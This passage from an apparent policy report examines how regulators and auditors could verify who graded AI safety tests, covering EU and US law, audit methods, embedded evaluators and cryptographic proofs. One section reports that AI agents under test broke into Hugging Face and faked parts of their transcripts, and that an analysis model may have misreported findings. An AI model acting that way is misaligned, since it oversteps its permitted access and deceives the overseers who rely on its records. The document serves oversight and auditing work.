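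On October 5, 2023, YouTube recorded 732,400 decisions, compared with a median of 112,800 a day. Almost all of them disabled advertisements, supposedly without automation. At a minute each, they would have taken 12,200 hours, or an eight-hour day for about 1,500 people. That is about three-quarters of the 1,974 moderators YouTube had reported for the first half of that year, according to figures that Papaevangelou and Votta collected. One person might have disabled thousands of a single advertiser's ads at once, but that would have required software to apply the decision to each ad.

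### What counts as "partially automated"?

The disagreement over Facebook and Instagram is about what counts as "fully automated", and it could easily arise in safety testing. Their owner, Meta, wrote that its technology removes most violating content automatically, but it never chose "fully automated" in the database. Trujillo and colleagues suggest Meta may have reasoned that its removals are not fully automated because human reviewers check how accurate its systems are. They reject this reasoning because no person is involved in the individual removal.

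If a developer's staff check 300 of 10,000 automated grades, all 10,000 are partially automated under the definition that Meta may have used, because people supervise the system. Under the researchers' definition, 9,700 are fully automated. A company could choose whichever definition made it look more careful or more efficient, without reporting anything false. Any law that required developers to disclose who graded a test would have to specify the definition in advance. The researchers' definition is better for outsiders because it describes what happened to each grade.

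### Common templates didn't fix the mismatches

In July 2025, the Commission introduced common templates for the transparency reports and changed the database to match. Trujillo and colleagues (2026) checked the first reports in the new format against 630 million database entries from the second half of 2025.

Many of the numbers still didn't match. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against users' content for breaking its terms, but the database contained only 170,000. Pinterest described 99% of its decisions in the database as partially automated and based on non-automated detection, but claimed very high levels of full automation in its report. Facebook and Instagram still hadn't marked any decisions as fully automated.

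YouTube's figures for advertisements are the most instructive because the totals nearly matched, with 49.0 million actions in the database and 48.3 million in the report, but the shares of automated actions were very different. The researchers measured the gap with Cohen's h, which runs from 0 for identical shares to about 3.14 for the largest possible difference. The result was 1.5, as large as the gap between, for example, 84% and 16%. An auditor who compared only the totals would have missed a major contradiction about how much of the work was automated.

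Instagram's case suggests that a company's records can disagree when it reconstructs some of them from logs. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) found that Instagram reported 18.0 million account terminations in one period but entered 12.6 million in the database. In the next period, it reported 18.5 million and entered 23.7 million. Instagram had acknowledged in its risk assessment that it produced some of the database entries afterwards from its logs, instead of taking them directly from the moderation process. Its auditor, Ernst & Young, also named the company's logging as an obstacle to checking whether the entries were complete. A developer that used old logs to work out who had graded a safety test could run into the same problem, even if it was trying to be honest.

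The largest platforms must also publish how accurate their automated moderation is. Most reported nearly perfect accuracy, but when violations are rare, a system can miss nearly all of them and still be right about almost everything. Facebook reported 100% accuracy but a recall of 52%, which means that its systems caught about half of the violations. For users' content, YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy and a recall of 0.15%, which is so low that YouTube may have calculated it incorrectly or in an unusual way. In a safety test with a 3% failure rate, a grader that passed every reply would be 97% accurate, so a law that required developers to publish only a grader's accuracy would achieve very little.

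Platforms that break the DSA risk fines of up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, but no platform seems to have paid one for false answers about automation. The Commission says in its *General FAQ* that it constantly monitors data quality and runs consistency checks. According to Sekwenz and colleagues, as of July 2025 the Commission's investigations hadn't disclosed any specific infringement of the articles that cover these reports.

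In *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025) proposed also comparing the reports and the database with the platforms' internal data. This seems the right remedy, because a mismatch between two public numbers shows only that at least one is wrong. According to Zornetta (2026), such proposals assume that transparency reports can guide public policy only if someone can reliably check the platforms' claims.

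### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act requires more detailed documentation than the DSA, but the public sees much less of it. The requirements depend on the type of product.

Annex IV of the EU AI Act lists what a company must include in its technical documentation for a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants. Where relevant, the company must describe where its training data came from and how it selected and labelled the data. It must also describe its testing procedures and metrics, and include test logs and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people.

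An honest description of a labelling procedure would normally show whether people or models did the labelling, although Annex IV doesn't specifically require developers to say so. A signature on a test report is less useful because the signer takes responsibility for the test but may not have graded anything. National regulators can demand these documents, but the public has no right to them. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

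Annex XI covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and has applied to new models since August 2025. Developers of these models, except some that release them openly, must document the type and origin of their training, testing and validation data, and how they obtained and selected it. Developers of the most powerful models must also describe their evaluation strategies in detail, including the results, criteria and metrics. If they did internal or external adversarial testing, which includes red teaming, they must describe the measures they put in place for it.

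None of these items mentions graders. A developer could write that it tested 10,000 replies, scored each from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and counted scores of 3 and above as failures. That would cover the criteria, the metric and the results without revealing whether a person or a model gave the scores. A regulator could argue that a "detailed" description has to include the grader, but the developer could reply that the annex would have listed the grader if that were required.

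The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, comes closer. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Its standard documentation form covers the methods and resources the developer used to annotate data, and any models it used to generate synthetic data. A developer that completed the form honestly would have to distinguish labels made by people from labels made by machines. However, the form covers training, testing and validation data, which don't clearly include the grades a model's replies receive in safety tests.

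The Code's safety chapter applies only to the most powerful models. Signatories must send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more. Officials could grade the replies themselves, but five samples would be unlikely to reveal human corrections. In the fake news test, five samples would have only a 5% chance of including any of the 100 transcripts whose grades people had changed. Because the requirement covers the model's inputs and outputs, the developer might not have to send the grades at all.

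OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, although the Act itself still applies to it.

Developers must give the documentation to the AI Office and national authorities on request, and both must protect trade secrets. Companies that build products on a model get less information. The public gets a summary of the training data and, from developers that signed the Code, a shortened version of the safety report where publication is necessary under the Code. Outsiders who suspect that a developer's claim of automation is false therefore can't check it against the documentation.

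The AI Office can request additional information that it needs to check whether a developer is complying, which would be more useful than any of these lists. Officials could ask how many grades in a particular test a person changed, but they don't have to. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect or misleading information in response to such a request.

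### Audits under state law

In 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest developers of frontier models, the most powerful AI models. The law, SB 315 or the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires them to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) also lists cybersecurity, internal governance and third-party evaluations among the subjects the framework must cover. From January 1, 2028, the companies must also hire an outside auditor every year. California and New York have similar laws but don't require audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

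Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law's phrase "an independent audit of compliance" and says it refers to the section on frameworks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a wider audit of the developer's internal controls and all its obligations under the Act. DLA Piper's narrower reading seems more likely because it follows the law's wording. The difference could matter because the Act also requires reports about each new model, and a claim about who did the grading is more likely to appear in those reports than in a general framework.

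Even under the narrower reading, the audit could cover how some tests are graded. If a developer promises in its framework that biologists will grade every answer in its weapons tests, an auditor would have to check that they did. A developer that promises only "rigorous evaluations" can use any grader, which leaves the auditor little to check. Developers write their own frameworks, so they have some control over what the auditor examines. Tests for everyday harms, such as offensive replies or fake news, would probably fall outside the audit, because the frameworks concern catastrophic risks.

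The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm. Grading records would surely qualify if the framework made a specific promise about grading. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do for audits of their financial accounts.

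The public would learn less than the auditor. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the developer has to publish only a "high-level summary" of the audit report, within 30 days of receiving it. The developer could state in that summary that it complied with its framework without mentioning graders.

Illinois law may also help expose false claims. The largest developers must set up an anonymous channel for employees to report concerns, give monthly updates to those who report, and send their directors a summary every quarter. An employee who knew that staff were secretly correcting a machine's grades could use this channel or call a state hotline. Raters who work for an intermediary may not have the same protection, because the rules refer to "covered employees".

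Two bills proposed in California in 2025 deal with audits, but neither would force a developer to open its grading to an auditor. Under SB 813, private organisations approved by the state would certify developers that met their safety standards. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be better protected in some lawsuits. A certifying organisation could choose to make access to grading a condition of certification. AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on independence and reporting.

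California's existing frontier law, in effect since January 2026, may be more relevant to false claims. It prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Suppose a company claims that experts graded its bioweapons tests when a model did. The state's attorney general could argue that this misrepresents how the company manages the risk, and seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The company would have a defence if it made the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds, for example if it didn't know that its contractors had secretly used a chatbot. A company that published the test result without mentioning the grader would have made no false statement about who did the grading, so it could not be penalised for one.

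### Fraud law punishes lies but permits silence

US securities law has the same gap. Its main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, bans false statements about important facts in connection with the purchase or sale of securities, such as shares. It also bans leaving out a fact if the omission makes something else the company said misleading. The rule covers private companies such as Nate as well as listed ones such as Presto. But in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that silence alone doesn't violate the part of the rule that covers misleading statements.

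Fraud law therefore puts a developer at risk only if it describes its graders. In the fake news test, the claim that "our grading was 96% automated" would be literally true but would omit that people lowered the published failure rate from 4% to 3%. Investors could call that a half-truth. The company could answer that people commonly use "automated" for processes with some human review, and that no reader would have assumed there was none. A careful company can avoid the argument by giving less detail, so fraud law on its own may make model reports vaguer.

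Investors would also have to show that the fact was important to them. Hiring 25 people to grade 10,000 transcripts in a week would cost about $50,000 at $50 an hour. That is so little for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that investors might not care if it lied about using them. It would be easier to show that a false claim about AI doing AI research was important, because investors may value a company largely on how quickly it can improve its models. In either case, the government or the investors must usually show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. That is difficult if a contractor several companies away used a chatbot without telling anyone.

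The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a false claim about safety testing in an advertisement could be illegal even if no investor saw it. The agency would still have to show that the claim was misleading and likely to influence customers.

A disclosure duty and fraud law would work better together. If every developer had to state how many grades people gave or changed in each test, developers could not stay silent, and a false number would be much easier to prosecute than a vague adjective. X's database entries show that mandatory answers can remain implausible for years if nobody enforces the requirement. Fraud law would give investors another reason to check, but it offers little to the hospitals, universities and journalists who rely on model reports, because private plaintiffs can sue for securities fraud only if they bought or sold the securities.

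## What could an auditor inside the company check?

Laws against false statements work only if someone can show that a statement is false, and the evidence about safety grading is inside the company. The developer runs the grader on its own computers, usually keeps the instructions and logs secret, and publishes only totals.

An auditor with access to the company's systems could compare its claim about who did the work with records it keeps for other purposes, such as payroll and managing its computers. There doesn't seem to be a published procedure for auditing who graded a safety test, but accountants check company books in a similar way, and most of their methods would apply here.

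### Fixing the claim and getting the records

If a developer writes in a model report that an automated grader scored all 50,000 transcripts in a safety test, the auditor and the developer would first have to agree on what that means. OpenAI thinks the most useful evaluation reports specify which claim the test setup was meant to examine. An exact version of the developer's claim might be: "Version 3 of our grader, with the attached instructions, produced every published verdict. Nobody, including contractors and the staff of other firms, changed a verdict or removed a transcript." The claim has to mention removal because deleting 200 failed transcripts would lower the failure rate without changing any verdicts.

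The auditor would also need a rule for how to count transcripts that a person read but didn't regrade. The disagreement over Facebook's and Instagram's moderation figures was about such a rule. The auditor should settle it before seeing any records, because afterwards the company could pick whichever definition fits the records.

The auditor would then ask for one row per transcript, with the grader's original verdict, the time, the grader's version, the final verdict and the account that made any change. As a quick first test, the auditor could recalculate the failure rate from these rows. If the result is 4% and the model report gives 3%, someone made a change or omission that the rows don't record.

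A spreadsheet is easy to edit, so the auditor should watch an engineer extract the rows from the database. Even then, the system may have overwritten the original verdicts, or the company may have filled in the rows later from old logs, as Instagram did with some of its entries in the EU's moderation database. Backups from the week of the test would help if the company kept them.

### Matching the grades to hours and model calls

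If people had graded the 50,000 transcripts at three minutes each, the work would have taken 2,500 hours, or about 16 full-time workers for a month. An auditor should find those hours in payroll records or an intermediary's invoices. At the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama in 2021, the work would have cost $31,250.

If a model graded the 50,000 transcripts, its usage logs should show at least 50,000 calls, each about as long as a transcript plus the grader's instructions. The total would normally be slightly higher because some calls fail. If 5% of calls failed and the software retried until it got an answer, the logs would show about 52,600 calls.

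The table gives the pattern that each of five situations would leave.

| What happened | Human hours in payroll or invoices | Grader calls in the company's logs |
|---|---|---|
| A model graded everything | Almost none | About 52,600 |
| People graded everything | 2,500 | None |
| People graded everything, and the company also ran the model as cover | 2,500 | About 52,600 |
| A model graded everything, and people reviewed 2,000 flagged transcripts | 100 | About 52,600 |
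| The company paid contractors to grade, and they secretly used a chatbot | 2,500 | None |

A company could cheaply run the model to hide that people produced the verdicts. If each call processed 3,000 tokens (pieces of words) and the model cost $5 per million tokens, 50,000 calls would cost $750. The auditor therefore has to do more than count calls, and should check that each logged answer matches the published verdict and that the calls were made before the company calculated its results. A company could still copy the human verdicts into a fake log, but it would also have to fake the dates and the computing records.

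A company could hide human grading from an auditor who checks only invoices and payroll. An invoice may list only "data services, August" or a project nickname the auditor doesn't recognize. Salaried employees often don't record how long they spend on each task, and 100 of them could each grade for 25 hours without adding to the payroll. The auditor would have to check the grading software's access logs to see who had opened the transcripts.

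In the fourth situation, people spent only 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of one person's time. Nobody would notice that in a large company's payroll, but those people could have changed the failure rate considerably. The fifth situation would look exactly like honest human grading to the auditor, because the contractors used chatbots on their own accounts. Only the intermediary's records of how the contractors worked, such as timings and keystrokes, would be likely to reveal it.

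### Running the grader again

To look for changed verdicts, the auditor could rerun the same grader, with the same instructions, on a random sample of transcripts and compare the results with the recorded verdicts. Some would differ by chance, because a language model doesn't always give the same answer twice, so the direction of the differences is more useful than their number. Chance changes from "safe" to "harmful" should be about as common as changes the other way, but staff who quietly corrected false alarms would have changed verdicts only from "harmful" to "safe".

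Suppose the grader gives a different verdict on 1% of transcripts when rerun, and staff changed 1,000 of the 50,000 verdicts from "harmful" to "safe". In a sample of 500, the auditor would expect about 12 or 13 transcripts that the company published as safe and the grader marked harmful in the rerun, and only two or three where the verdicts were reversed. Chance alone would rarely produce such a lopsided result.

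If staff had changed only 250 verdicts, the sample would show about five against two or three, a gap that could easily be chance. Rerunning the grader on all 50,000 transcripts would show roughly 500 against 250, which chance would almost never produce. The extra calls cost so little that a company would have no good financial reason to refuse.

Software alone could also produce a lopsided result. If it resubmitted only the failures, in case the grader was wrong the first time, the published results would lean towards "safe" in the same way. The auditor would have to read some of the disputed transcripts and check their logs to find out whether people or software caused the lean.

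The company could also cheat by handing over a different grader, such as one it trained afterwards on the corrected verdicts, which would reproduce the published results very well. An auditor could rule this out if the company had recorded a cryptographic fingerprint of the original grader before the test. Without a fingerprint, the auditor has to take the company's word that the grader is the original. If the company has since retired the original, it may not be able to run it at all.

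### Interviews and an unannounced visit

The auditor should separately interview the engineers who ran the test and the people who managed any contractors, because they know things that nobody wrote down, such as whether a manager asked for some verdicts to be "cleaned up" before a launch. The auditor should also ask each of them to demonstrate the software. If a reviewer's screen has a button for overruling the grader, staff could change verdicts, and the access logs can show how often they did.

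Employees may not feel free to answer an auditor's questions. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were "afraid to speak". OpenAI disputes this account. Either way, employees who have followed the story may well say as little as possible to an auditor.

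An auditor could visit unannounced, bring 200 new transcripts and time the grading. One person would need ten hours, and even 16 people would need nearly 40 minutes, so verdicts that came back in five minutes would almost certainly be a machine's. But this would prove only that the automated grader exists, and SpinVox's demonstration had the same weakness. Watching the safety team on an ordinary working day, when no one has prepared them, is better evidence, although the graders may work for an intermediary in another country. The visit also can't establish who graded earlier tests.

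### How much access would the audit need?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send requests to a system and observe its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the system's inner workings, such as its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and tested the system, including its code, documentation, data and internal evaluation results.

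These kinds of access are usually discussed as steps towards understanding a model, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should get at least black-box access because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system. An auditor checking who graded a chatbot's replies mainly needs outside-the-box access to the company's records, because neither questioning the chatbot nor studying its weights would show this. The auditor also needs black-box access to the grader for the rerun.

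Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had, since readers can't interpret the results otherwise. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that external evaluators often get little time and limited information and access to models, and that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors have more access to non-public information and trust the company's statements less. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues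 don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet.

By this scale, nobody can currently rule out that a determined developer is lying about its graders. But Brundage and colleagues describe audits of whole companies, including their security, computing hardware and decision-making. Whether people changed the grades in one test is a much smaller question. An audit at about AAL-2 could probably catch careless or half-hearted deception, because the payroll, the model logs and the rerun would all have to agree. It would have difficulty catching a company that had falsified all three.

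### What METR received from OpenAI

The best-documented example of outsiders examining a leading developer's internal records concerns a security incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what OpenAI then let the three investigators examine. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for the research organisation Redwood Research.

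The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They received about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and copies of more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. OpenAI set which dates and questions the investigation covered. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000.

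For the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the break-in. They reported that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI responded with 1,196 transcripts from a simpler, broader search. An auditor of grading should expect the same problem, because a company that offers "the relevant transcripts" has already chosen which ones to include, even if in good faith.

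The investigators also tested the larger set by drawing 100 of the agents' messages at random and trying to find the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The same method would work for a grading audit. If 5% of the published verdicts had no matching entry in the grader's logs, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time.

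Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents had faked small parts of more than 7% of the transcripts, and they couldn't rule out larger changes that they had missed. A grading log is a less likely target for tampering, since a grader that only returns verdicts can't edit its records, though one that can use tools on the company's network might be able to.

The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own model and one of the two involved in the break-in. One analysis agent initially missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators disclosed all this, and added that they couldn't be sure the model hadn't deceived them. Their report is a rare example of investigators stating clearly which parts of their work machines did. An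 audit of 50,000 grades would depend much less on a model's judgement, because ordinary software can match rows and count differences.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also admitted that they knew, while negotiating and writing the report, that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They stand by their conclusions, but a grading audit that depends on an invitation would put the auditor under the same pressure.

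The terms were looser than in METR's ordinary testing. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before publication.

### Embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work within the company and have access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise. In negotiations as recently as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed people quoted in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. The companies worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals, and one idea under discussion was to have employees watch them work. Anthropic said that the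 report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval over full reports.

Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on October 15. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise those redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

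METR's staff at Anthropic are probably better placed than any other outsiders to check who graded a safety test. They don't need to know a model's architecture for that, and a risk assessment team could normally see test results and the software that produced them. The team would have no ordinary reason to see payroll or an intermediary's invoices, so METR would probably have to ask for those. Nothing published suggests that METR plans to check who graded the tests.

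Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers work on narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to describe their graders in this area, so a question about grading would fit the review, but SecureBio could publish the answer only with Anthropic's approval.

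OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations.

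Transluce's assignment comes closest to a grading audit, because OpenAI will give it the evaluations, the relevant results and access to researchers. Someone judging an evaluation's quality would normally want to know how reliable the grader is. Transluce may also find out whether staff changed any verdicts, but that depends on whether it asks and whether the results OpenAI supplies include the original verdicts.

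An agreement can limit how an auditor uses interviews. Under Apollo's terms with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Suppose an employee told Apollo that staff had corrected an automated grader's verdicts. If OpenAI refused to attest to this and the logs were gone, the public would learn only that OpenAI had declined to attest to something.

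Critics say OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise. thezvi points out that the evaluators have no access to Slack and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to and in many cases approves each member of the research teams. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but thezvi, who welcomes the agreements as a first step, largely agrees about the access. OpenAI calls this the first phase and says longer engagements will follow.

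### The external auditor in the White House accord

On September 29, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino describes it as voluntary (*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive reports from both the internal team and the outside reviewer.

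The outside auditor will assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to a passage quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This seems to cover claims about live monitoring better than claims about testing. If a company says software watches all its agents and pages a person when something goes wrong, the auditor could check whether the software does so and whether anyone answers. A past safety test is evidence about a model, so a company could argue that who graded it has nothing to do with whether its controls work.

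According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to set standards. One company's auditor could therefore inspect grading logs while another's reads a summary, and both companies would have kept their promise. OpenAI already says its agreements with the four evaluators support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

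### Cost, secrecy and independence

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but Krell says banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure. He expects six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

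He is probably right about the company as a whole, but checking one test is a much smaller job. If two auditors needed three weeks and charged $300 an hour, the check would cost $72,000. Auditing every test in a long model report would be expensive, so the auditor could choose some at random after publication. If a report contained 100 tests and misdescribed the grading of ten, a random sample of three would include at least one of those ten 27% of the time, and a sample of ten would do so 67% of the time. Samples this small would usually miss a lie about just one test.

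A better objection is that an auditor with real access could leak weapons-related answers, customers' conversations or training methods. Most of the audit doesn't require any of these. The auditor can match verdicts, times and account numbers without seeing what the chatbot wrote, and can run the grader on the company's own machines without taking anything away. Only the disputed transcripts need a reader, who could work on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for the most sensitive material. To reduce leaks between companies, METR doesn't share its embedded team's work with its other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on different projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

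The hardest problem is that the companies choose their auditors and sometimes pay them. Anthropic named Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will fund the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture also appears not to meet one of Anthropic's own requirements, that evaluators have no financial or operational dependence on the company.

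Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors and AI companies publicly disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and that people who move between the two wait before starting work. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, like the board that oversees the accountants of listed companies in the United States. Some of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which could gain business from more auditing, although these rules would bind their employers too. In *Schellman CEO*, a commentary in Fortune, Desai (2026), whose firm sells AI audits, sees a "giant loophole" in the White House accord and asks who audits the auditors.

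Most of a grading audit is arithmetic, so a second auditor, chosen by someone other than the company, could repeat the matching from the same records in a few days and should get the same totals. The company would have to keep the original verdicts, the usage logs and the grader itself, but the accord's four layers don't require it to keep any of them.

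## Can cryptography or secure hardware prove that a model did the grading?

An auditor who matches grades against a company's logs has to trust that nobody edited the logs first. Cryptography and secure hardware can remove much of the need for that trust by proving that a particular model produces a particular score, sometimes without revealing the model. It is much harder to prove that no person influenced the score.

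### Publishing a fingerprint of the grader, then rerunning it

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of its automated grader without revealing the grader, and if it later gives an auditor a different grader, the hashes won't match. Cryptographers call the published hash a commitment.

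For the hypothetical fake news test, the procedure could be:

1. Before the test, the developer publishes a hash of the grader's weights, instructions and settings.
2. When the grader has finished the 10,000 transcripts, the developer publishes a hash of the transcripts and verdicts.
3. The auditor picks some transcripts at random, checks that the files match both hashes, and reruns the grader on them.

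The auditor has to choose the sample after the second hash is public, because otherwise the developer could correct only the sampled rows. If people had already changed 100 verdicts, a random 300 would include at least one changed verdict about 95% of the time. The developer needn't reveal the other transcripts. If it hashes each row and then combines the hashes in pairs until one is left, it can prove any row was on the original list by supplying 14 more hashes.

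Commitments can also prove the order of events. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) describes a protocol that fixed the scores of seven model judges on a blockchain before revealing which models had written the answers, so nobody could then adjust a score to favour a particular company.

Rerunning a model doesn't always give the same answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model, with random choice switched off, gave 80 different outputs when run 1,000 times on the same input. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and that order can depend on how busy the server is. *DiFR* reduces the problem by having the provider and the auditor use the same random seed, the number that determines a model's "random" choices. More than 98% of tokens then matched. The method could detect within 300 tokens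 whether a provider had secretly used a cruder version of the model. It requires no extra work from the provider, and the auditor only has to run the model once over each sampled output. The largest model tested, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has about 30 billion weights.

A safety verdict may be a single token, which gives an auditor much less evidence than a longer output would. If the grader strongly favoured "harmful" and the record has "safe", rerunning the grader will expose the change. But if the grader was nearly undecided, rounding alone could have flipped the verdict, so the auditor would still have to check many verdicts for a bias in one direction.

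Some methods also save a compact record of the model's internal calculations. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this record doesn't prove the model wrote the text, because a person could type a verdict, feed it through the model and save a valid record. They call the record a proof of "reconstructability", not of "generation authenticity".

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check a model's internal calculations. The provider commits to all of them, then reveals a few randomly chosen paths from the output back to the input. This takes milliseconds, and the researchers tested it on models up to Llama-2-7B. Their formal argument covers a provider that used a substantially different model. For other ways of forging the calculations, they have only experiments, in which every forgery they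 tried failed.

Rerunning a grader also requires its weights, which developers guard closely, so the public would have to trust an auditor the developer had given access to.

### Proving a score without revealing the grader

With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can convince anyone that it did a calculation correctly while keeping some of the numbers secret. Outsiders can check the proof without the grader's weights or an auditor.

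This is possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables, A and B, with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns each takes a billion multiplications. To check a claimed answer C, a sceptic can pick a random list of 1,000 numbers, r, and test whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

That takes only three million multiplications. If any entry in C is wrong, and the sceptic picks each number from two billion possibilities, the test passes at most one time in two billion. Modern proof systems use related random checks for every step of the model. They add commitments so the company can't change its numbers after seeing the check.

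South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied zero-knowledge proofs to test scores in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. They convert a model into a large set of equations and run it on the test questions as usual. For each answer, they then generate a proof that a model whose weights have the published hash gives that output for that input. Anyone can check the proofs and add up the score. A further proof can confirm the total without revealing the individual answers.

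The largest language model South's team tested, nanoGPT, had only 250,000 parameters. Each new token needed its own proof, which took 2,781 seconds (46 minutes) to generate and 2.69 seconds to check. Proving times have since fallen quickly. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports 14 seconds on a laptop for a nanoGPT of that size, compared with the 237 seconds reported by the makers of the toolkit that South's team used.

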